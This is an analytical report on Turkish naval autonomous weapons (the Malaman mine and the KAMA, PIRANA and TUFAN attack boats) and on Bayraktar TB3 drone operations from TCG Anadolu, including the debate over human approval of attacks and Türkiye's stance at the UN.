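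Malaman selects its target after it is laid. *Turkish Navy Deploys MALAMAN Smart Bottom Mine* (Ozberk, 2026) describes the mine's three kinds of sensor. One detects sound, such as engine and propeller noise, another detects the way a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the third measures the change in water pressure as a ship passes overhead. The mine's electronics compare these readings with criteria that people programmed before laying it, and detonate the charge if they match.

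A mine can also have a ship counter, which delays firing until a set number of ships have come by. A typical counter set to three, for example, lets two suitable ships pass and fires the mine at the third. This helps the mine catch a valuable ship travelling behind its escorts, and it means minesweepers can't assume a channel is safe just because one ship got through.

An operator can't easily supervise any of this. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a few metres, and Malaman can lie as deep as 100 metres. Navies also want mines to wait unattended, sometimes for months. People therefore make their decision when they program and lay the mine, perhaps long before the ship that sets it off has left port.

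How well Malaman chooses its targets is uncertain. Ümit Kıyak, a deputy general manager at the state arms maker MKE, said in August 2026 that it doesn't explode under fishing boats or other small, low-value ships. Habertürk's *Gemi delen PİRANA, hedef seçen MALAMAN* summarises this as an ability to tell civilian ships from warships, which is a much bigger claim. Kıyak's description doesn't cover large ferries or tankers, whose noise, magnetism and pressure could resemble a warship's more than a fishing boat's do. Malaman's makers told Naval News that they had detonated one at sea in February 2024, but they haven't published tests of how often it confuses different types of ship.

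### KAMA, TUFAN and decisions after launch

One-way attack boats raise a similar problem, except that they search for the target. KAMA, from ULAQ's builders, is 6.4 metres long, can exceed 50 knots and carries up to 200 kg. According to Army Recognition's *ULAQ KAMA Debuts at IDEF 2025 as Türkiye Reinforces Asymmetric Naval Defense* (2025), it has remote, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes, can visually match "predefined targets", and can detonate its charge by remote command or on contact.

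Under remote control, an operator watches the camera picture after launch and can turn the boat away until the last moment. In the fully autonomous mode, a person might only choose before launch what the software should look for, and the software then determines whether the ship in front of the camera matches. Army Recognition writes that KAMA preserves operator control "when needed", which suggests that an operator's confirmation is optional. Another risk is that the contact fuse would go off if KAMA hit the wrong boat on the way.

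A decision made at launch can also go out of date. KAMA has a range of over 200 nautical miles, and even at 50 knots it would need four hours to cover 200. A ship steaming at 15 knots would move 60 nautical miles in that time. KAMA would then need either updated directions or permission to search for the target, and a wider search would take in more ships that the software could mistake for it.

If the camera recognises a ship 2 km away, a boat travelling at 50 knots reaches it in 78 seconds. An operator with a good picture could call off the attack in that time, but might not manage it after watching something else.

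KAMA's role in TURNAS 2026, Türkiye's exercise for unmanned naval systems, is unclear. The exercise ran from 19 to 27 October in the Gulf of Antalya (Öztürk, 2026, *TB-3 ve Aksungur İHA'lardan tam isabet*) and involved 41 systems from 17 companies (DHA, 2026, *Antalya Körfezi'ndeki TURNAs-2026 Tatbikatı ile insansız sistemlerin gücü sergilendi*). A month later, Yeni Akit mentioned the exercise alongside KAMA's specifications in its coverage of a presentation by ULAQ Global. But Anadolu Agency names PİRANA, a competitor from MKE, as the boat that made an attack with explosives aboard on the day for invited observers. Kıyak says PİRANA too has manual, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes. Anadolu Agency doesn't report which mode the navy used, so the attack doesn't show whether software has ever chosen a target for one of these boats.

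The evidence for AI-aided attacks by ASELSAN's TUFAN is even weaker. Breaking Defense reported in *One-way attack drones under the spotlight at SAHA 2026* (2026) that TUFAN carries a camera pod and an antenna, and ASELSAN's chief executive spoke of "a new level of autonomy" when presenting it. The claim of AI-supported target detection in *SAHA 2026* (Yaylali, 2026) is about KILIÇ, an underwater attack craft that ASELSAN unveiled at the same time, not TUFAN. Detecting a target also comes three steps before releasing a weapon.

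### Türkiye's position and the operator's approval

Türkiye supports human control in principle but opposes a treaty that would require it. In 2025 it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that "meaningful human control" should guide military AI (Türkiye, 2025). It gave more detail in September 2026, in a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons.

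The Turkish delegate said references to control and human judgement shouldn't be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the draft to allow autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". The delegate said the group's work shouldn't become the basis for a binding treaty. These words come from an automatic United Nations transcript, so the official text may differ slightly.

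On a generous reading, this position would permit KAMA's fully autonomous mode, because a person would authorise the area and the type of target and the software would do the rest. But the delegate didn't mention KAMA or any other weapon, and Türkiye may apply stricter rules at home than it accepts in a treaty.

According to the group's chair, a weapon counts as autonomous under the group's working description if people give it a category of target, such as frigates, and it selects which ships to attack. If people pick out a particular formation of ships, they have chosen the targets themselves. For KAMA, "predefined targets" could mean either a particular formation or a category. Malaman seems to be given a category, although the chair's explanation didn't mention mines.

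The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair (United Nations, 2026), but the report isn't binding. In November the convention's member states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Türkiye can therefore still largely decide, within the existing laws of war, whether an operator must approve an attack by a Turkish boat.

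The main argument for requiring human approval is that a person can notice things the programmers didn't anticipate, such as a warship rescuing survivors or a fishing boat that has drifted alongside it. Approval also makes it easier to establish who was responsible for a mistake. Türkiye's *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace* warns that responsibility could become uncertain if an AI-enabled system hits the wrong target. A working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), supports specific requirements for human judgement and control, along with a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit.

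The main argument against relying on an operator's approval is that it requires a working data link when an opponent has most reason to jam it. Approval can also become a formality. If one operator supervised one of the navy's planned groups of four boats on that 78-second approach, each boat would get less than 20 seconds of attention. An operator who sees a blurred ship that the software has labelled "frigate" will probably accept the label.

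There is a strong case for requiring an operator's approval before ULAQ or MARLIN fires on patrol, because a boat that loses contact can hold its fire and return to base. If a one-way boat holds its fire, both the boat and the chance to attack may be lost. Pressure to allow attacks without approval is therefore likely to arise over one-way boats such as KAMA and TUFAN, and it will grow as jamming improves.

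## How Bayraktar TB3 drones operate from TCG Anadolu

Software flies the Bayraktar TB3 off TCG Anadolu's deck and lands it, while people at a control station aboard the ship supervise. The TB3 is a propeller aircraft 8.35 metres long with a 14-metre wingspan. According to Naval News' *Bayraktar TB3 Takes off and land aboard Turkish carrier*, it weighs up to 1,450 kg, including 280 kg of payload, and can fly for more than 24 hours. Türkiye had planned the ship for a much heavier and faster aircraft.

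### From F-35B jets to drones

Anadolu's design is based on the Spanish assault ship *Juan Carlos I*, which has a ramp at the bow. Türkiye meant Anadolu to carry the F-35B, an American stealth fighter that takes off from a short deck and lands vertically. The United States expelled Türkiye from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying the Russian S-400 air defence system, which Washington feared could compromise the jet's security. Work on the ship had already begun, so Türkiye decided to put its own drones aboard, as Jennings reported in *Turkey showcases Anadolu unmanned air wing*. Trevithick (2024) writes in *TB3 Operates From Turkey’s ‘Drone Carrier’ Amphibious Assault Ship* that there was also talk of buying second-hand Harrier jump jets, but it ended as relations with Washington cooled.

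In December 2021 the head of SSB said that the navy would receive Anadolu in its original design and that the TB3 would follow when ready, according to Janes' *Turkey set to deliver LPD Anadolu early next year to original design* (2021). The ship entered service in April 2023, and a TB3 first landed on it 19 months later.

Officials had planned to fit the flight deck with a roller system at the bow to help launch drones, arresting gear to stop them, and safety nets. Arresting gear normally catches a hook under the aircraft's tail, which is awkward on a TB3 because its propeller is at the back. Naval News' *Here is how UAVs will be recovered aboard TCG Anadolu* reported that Baykar's Selçuk Bayraktar described the nets as a precaution, since the drone would stop before reaching them. The TB3 ended up operating without any of this equipment, which TurDef's *Bayraktar TB3 Performs Naval Strike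 at Steadfast Dart 2026* (2026) attributes to its strong landing gear and its ability to fly slowly without stalling.

The electronics needed more work. In *What TCG Anadolu's New Antennas Reveal About Türkiye's Naval Future*, Yaylali (2026) describes many new antennas, including two very large ones for satellite links, and concludes that the navy intends to fly drones from the ship permanently. In February 2026 the software company Havelsan said it had finished testing a connection between the TB3 and ADVENT, the combat management system it supplies.

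### Taking off

The TB3's wings fold to save space in the hangar, and the crew has to get them unfolded and locked before a flight. The ship then turns into the wind and speeds up. Wings need a certain speed through the air, not along the deck, so a headwind and the ship's own movement both shorten the run:

deck run = (take-off airspeed − wind over the deck)² ÷ (2 × acceleration)

Baykar hasn't published the TB3's takeoff airspeed or acceleration, so this calculation uses assumed values of 35 m/s and 2 m/s², and it ignores the ramp. From a stationary ship in still air, the drone would need about 306 metres to take off, which is more than the ship's length. If the ship makes 20 knots into a 10-knot wind, air flows over the deck at 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s. The drone would then have to gain only 19.6 m/s, which would take about 96 metres. On a windless day, with the ship at its top speed of 20.5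 knots, it would need about 150 metres.

The ramp's 12-degree slope gives some extra margin, because the drone in the example would leave it climbing at about 4 m/s and could keep accelerating before it began to sink. Baykar practised on a ramp with the same slope at its test centre in Keşan, where a TB3 made its first ramp take-off in June 2024, according to Naval Today's *Türkiye’s Bayraktar TB3 UCAV wraps up ‘historic’ flight test off TCG Anadolu* (2024).

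Anadolu has to hold a steady course into the wind while a drone takes off or lands, even if that takes the ship towards an opponent.

### The mission

Janes gives the TB3 a mission radius of 2,200 km. At its cruising speed of 125 knots (about 230 km/h), the drone would take 19 hours to fly that far and back, leaving about five hours of a 24-hour flight for its mission. It could spend nearly 20 hours over an area 500 km away.

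The control station communicates with the drone directly by radio, or by satellite when the drone is beyond the horizon. A camera turret under the fuselage finds targets and marks them with a laser to guide the TB3's usual weapon, a small bomb called the MAM-L. ULAQ's Cirit missiles are guided in the same way.

People decide when the TB3 drops its weapons. In an important trial in the Baltic in February 2026, staff from the manufacturer, Baykar, controlled the drone and its weapons from aboard the ship, according to The Aviationist's *Turkey’s TB3 UCAV Flies from TCG Anadolu in NATO’s Steadfast Dart 26* (2026). The drone was a prototype, so the firing is weak evidence of how well navy crews can operate the TB3 by themselves.

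### Landing, and what "fully autonomous" means

Landing is harder than taking off because the runway moves. At 20 knots the ship travels about 600 metres during the last minute of an approach. It also pitches in the waves. If the bow dips by one degree just before the drone crosses the stern, some 100 metres behind the middle of the ship, the stern rises by about 1.75 metres.

Between 28 May and 2 June 2025, Baykar tested camera-guided landing. According to Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR TB3 COMPLETES 100 SORTIES ONBOARD VESSEL* (2025), the software detected the ship, identified the runway, followed its lines and estimated the landing angle from the view below. The company doesn't explain how the software estimated the angle, but the deck's apparent shape would be enough. From far astern, a deck 200 metres long and 32 metres wide looks about 33 per cent as tall as it is wide when viewed from three degrees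 above the horizontal, and 44 per cent from four degrees. Software can use this ratio to detect whether the drone is too high or too low, even when jamming blocks satellite positioning.

The drone stops with its wheel brakes. If it touches down at an airspeed of 35 m/s, again with 30 knots of wind over the deck, and brakes at an assumed 3 m/s², it stops in 64 metres. On a slippery deck that allowed only 1 m/s², it would need 192 metres, nearly the whole flight deck. Baykar's *FLAWLESS PERFORMANCE BY BAYRAKTAR TB3 UCAV IN THE HARSH CONDITIONS* (2026) mentions that the crew had to clear ice from the runway in the Baltic, and the longer stopping distance may be why.

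Baykar's *BULL’S EYE FROM BAYRAKTAR TB3 AT SEAWOLF EXERCISE* (2025) states that take-off, landing and control in flight all run "fully autonomously" through the station aboard the ship. As with the boats, an operator most likely still starts each phase, watches it and can perhaps call it off. The same release also describes an armed flight against "designated" targets as fully autonomous, which suggests that people had picked the targets.

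Baykar also says that the drone lands without "landing support equipment". This seems to refer to hooks, wires and nets, because the ship does have a radar that helps aircraft land in bad weather, the Leonardo SPN-720 listed by Baird Maritime. It isn't publicly known whether the TB3 uses this radar, or how the drone found the deck in the flights before the camera tests.

Baykar hasn't published how much wind or ship movement the system can handle, or how many approaches the software or an operator broke off. It also hasn't explained what a drone does if it returns to the ship without a data link. This information would be more useful than a count of successful landings, because a system that lands drones well 300 times in moderate seas could still fail in heavy seas.

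### Was it a world first?

On 19 November 2024 a TB3 took off from Anadolu, flew for 46 minutes and landed back on deck. Baykar called it the first unmanned aircraft to take off from and land on a "short-deck ship".

Drones had flown from ships long before that. *Behold The Turkish Navy's Drone Aircraft Carrier* reports that the US Navy launched rocket-boosted reconnaissance drones from the carrier USS Ranger in 1969 and 1970. In 2013 an experimental American jet drone, the X-47B, landed itself on a carrier, though it used a catapult to take off and a hook and wire to stop.

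The closest precedent is the Mojave, an American drone of roughly the TB3's size. It took off from and landed on the British carrier HMS Prince of Wales in November 2023, as Breaking Defense reported in *Turkey joins drone-carrier operations club with first takeoff and landing*. Another American drone, a Gray Eagle, took off from South Korea's assault ship Dokdo a week before the TB3's flight, but it landed ashore.

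Baykar's claim therefore depends on the word "short". HMS Prince of Wales is about 280 metres long, only some 50 metres longer than Anadolu. The TB3 does seem to be the first drone of its size to have both taken off from and landed on an assault ship. Türkiye stands apart, though, because TB3s have now flown from Anadolu for two years, whereas the Mojave flight was a demonstration.

### The flying record

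| Date | Total flight hours | Total sorties | Sorties from the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | 1,080 | 551 | 42 |
| 2 June 2025 | 1,167 | 709 | 101 |
| 4 December 2026 | over 10,000 | over 3,275 | 359 |

All these totals come from Baykar, and the latest was reported in *Bayraktar TB3 10 bin uçuş saatini aştı!* (Akça, 2026). A sortie is one flight. Between the first two dates the drones made 158 flights in 87 hours, an average of 33 minutes, so many must have been practice take-offs and landings. Flights since then have averaged almost three and a half hours. Only about one in nine has been from the ship, so the 10,000 hours are better evidence of the aircraft's reliability than of how well it operates at sea.

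The defence ministry published its own count on 9 November 2026. According to DHA's *MSB*, the TB3 had made "355 landings and take-offs" on the ship and nine firings. This could mean 355 of each or 355 in total, which would be about 178 flights. A month later Baykar gave a figure of 359 sorties, which suggests 355 of each. The numbers of landings and take-offs may not match exactly, because a drone sometimes takes off from the ship and lands ashore.

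The ministry's count of nine firings is harder to reconcile with Baykar's accounts of four exercises between May 2025 and February 2026, in which drones flying from the ship launched at least 11 weapons in total. The ministry may have counted a salvo of two bombs as one firing, or counted only some of the trials.

After the first flight, a TB3 took off and landed four times in one day in April 2025, with the last flight at sunset, according to Naval News' *BAYRAKTAR TB3 UCAV Completes Four Successful Autonomous Sorties Aboard TCG Anadolu* (2025). Three days later, two drones operated from the ship at the same time.

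Two TB3s flew the first strike from the ship on 14 May, dropping four MAM-Ls on an island off Antalya. Baykar says all four hit. Janes reported that both drones then returned to Anadolu, but Baykar says one landed at Dalaman on the mainland. Baykar is probably right, since it gives each aircraft's number and had no reason to invent a landing ashore.

Most accounts of these trials repeat Baykar's press releases, but in October 2025 a Janes reporter watched two TB3s take off with weapons and return after the firing trials (Yaylali, 2025, *Türkiye showcases naval UAS capability during Exercise ‘Deniz Kurdu 2025’*).

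NATO officers saw the TB3 at Steadfast Dart, an exercise in the Baltic in February 2026. One dropped two MAM-L munitions on a floating target while General Ingo Gerhartz, who commands one of the alliance's joint headquarters, was aboard Anadolu. Several days later, a TB3 flew towards Estonia and back, covering 1,700 km in eight hours, and was visible on public flight-tracking websites. The Aviationist also reported 232 naval sorties "during the exercise". This is almost certainly the running total since 2024, because it falls between the totals of 101 in June 2025 and 359 in December 2026.

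In September 2026 the TB3 began practising hunting submarines. It dropped two sonobuoys, floating microphones that pick up underwater sound and send it to an aircraft by radio. Equipment on the drone processed signals from these buoys and from others dropped by a crewed patrol aircraft. The drone released four more buoys in October and made another launch in November. Baykar doesn't claim that the buoys found a submarine. A large patrol aircraft can carry more than a hundred buoys, so the drone is more likely to fill gaps in a search than to run one.

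There is much less evidence of jamming. Baykar's December 2026 announcement mentions new electronic warfare abilities, but *Bayraktar TB3, TCG Anadolu'dan Otonom Uçuş Gerçekleştirdi* (Kalaycı, 2026) gives no details. TurDef's *ASELSAN’s UAV EW Pods Demonstrated in Naval Warfare Scenario* reports that two drone-carried pods jammed a ship's radar in an exercise. One pod detects radars and the other jams them. TurDef doesn't name the drone, so it may not have been a TB3. Together the pods weigh 75 kg, over a quarter of what a TB3 can carry.

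### Controlling a boat through a drone

In December 2025, a TB3 from Anadolu helped an Albatros-S boat attack a target off Antalya while military delegations from five countries watched. Naval News dates the strike to 4 December, but Baykar's *SHOW OF FORCE IN THE BLUE HOMELAND* (2025), published that day, has a dateline of 3 December, so the strike may have happened a day earlier.

The boat received its commands through the drone's data link, steered to the target and hit it. Baykar describes remote control, so a person was presumably giving the commands and the drone was passing them on. Naval News writes of a drone's ability to "remotely command" a boat, which could suggest that the TB3 made the decisions. Baykar doesn't say where the person was, or how much of the steering the boat's own software did.

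By the radio-horizon formula used earlier for the boats' data links, a TB3 at 3,000 metres can reach a boat with a 4-metre antenna from about 234 km away (4.12 × (√3,000 + √4)), about eight times as far as from a 25-metre mast. If Anadolu's antenna is 40 metres up, an assumed height, the ship and drone have a line of sight up to about 250 km. With the drone relaying signals from about halfway, the boat could in theory be more than 450 km from the ship if the radios were powerful enough.

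The target was a "killer tomato", a large inflatable that navies use for gunnery practice. It can't dodge, shoot at the drone or jam its link. The trial showed that the connection works, but a real opponent would try to disable the drone first.

### What the drones are worth in a war

Kasapoglu (2026) calls the Baltic firing the debut of a new concept of naval warfare. Others are less sure, and Shephard's *Anadolu showcases Turkiye's indigenous endeavours* asks whether the drone carrier will "take off" at all.

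One objection to the TB3 is its small payload. It can carry 280 kg of weapons, while an F-35B can carry about 6,800 kg, 24 times as much. According to Shephard's *Will TB3 help Anadolu recover from F-35 fiasco?*, the navy expected Anadolu to hold up to 50 TB3s, which could carry 14 tonnes in total. But Baykar's *Bayraktar TB3 UCAV MAKES A SHOW OF FORCE AT NATO EXERCISE* (2026) reports only three aboard in the Baltic, which could carry 840 kg in total.

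The TB3's small weapons are enough to destroy small targets. In April 2026, a TB3 from TCG Anadolu destroyed a one-way attack boat in an exercise (C4 Defence, 2026). However, a MAM-L munition weighs only about 22 kg and would be more likely to damage a frigate's radar than to sink the frigate. According to TurDef, the drone can instead find the target for a heavier anti-ship missile fired from elsewhere.

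The TB3 is also slow. At cruising speed it would take about ten minutes to cross 40 km of defended airspace, which a jet flying at 900 km/h crosses in under three. Ukraine used the TB3's predecessor, the TB2, to great effect early in Russia's invasion, but used it much less once Russian air defences were better organised. Baykar's response is to have the TB3 fire from further away. In March 2025 a TB3 hit a target at sea from over 50 km away with a supersonic missile, the UAV-122. That distance would keep it clear of short-range defences, but many warships carry missiles that reach further.

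Flying lower would make the drone harder to detect but shorten the range over which it could relay commands to a boat. A ship's radar 25 metres above the water can detect a TB3 at 3,000 metres from as far as 246 km, but one at 100 metres only from about 62 km. At 100 metres, the drone could relay commands only to boats up to 49 km away.

Azman argues in *Bayraktar TB3 Participates in C-UAS Drills at Steadfast Dart* that slow aircraft are useful because drones can stay in place for more than half a day, while fighters need time to take off and arrive. This helps when watching a stretch of sea or looking for other drones, but not against fighters, which a TB3 can neither catch nor escape. Anadolu carries only short-range missiles and guns, so without jets it depends on escorts or land-based aircraft for protection. Two frigates sailed with it to the Baltic.

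The drone's dependence on data links is harder to judge from outside. The ship has many antennas as backups, and the drone can land using its camera, without satellite positioning. But an operator has to see the drone's video to approve a strike, and there is no public record of a TB3 flying a mission from the ship under heavy jamming.

Its performance in bad weather is more impressive. Baykar says the TB3 was the only aircraft at the exercise able to fly in snow and strong wind on 17 February 2026. In TRT World's *Why Western navies are adopting UAV carrier concept from Türkiye’s TCG Anadolu*, a supporter named Casin goes further, saying it made accurate strikes when some NATO aircraft couldn't operate. Casin appears to merge two events, since Baykar describes the flight on the 17th as a demonstration after the strikes. Commanders can also accept more risk with a drone, because they ground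 crewed aircraft partly to protect the people aboard.

The TB3 gives Anadolu long-range surveillance and a light strike force, but it doesn't replace the F-35B. Baykar and the Italian company Leonardo formed a joint venture in 2025 to build TB3s in Italy, and Leonardo's chief executive said that certification for Italian ships would take place in 2026. The Italian Navy already flies F-35Bs and would use TB3s alongside them, so its experience may soon show how much the drone adds to a navy that has the jets.
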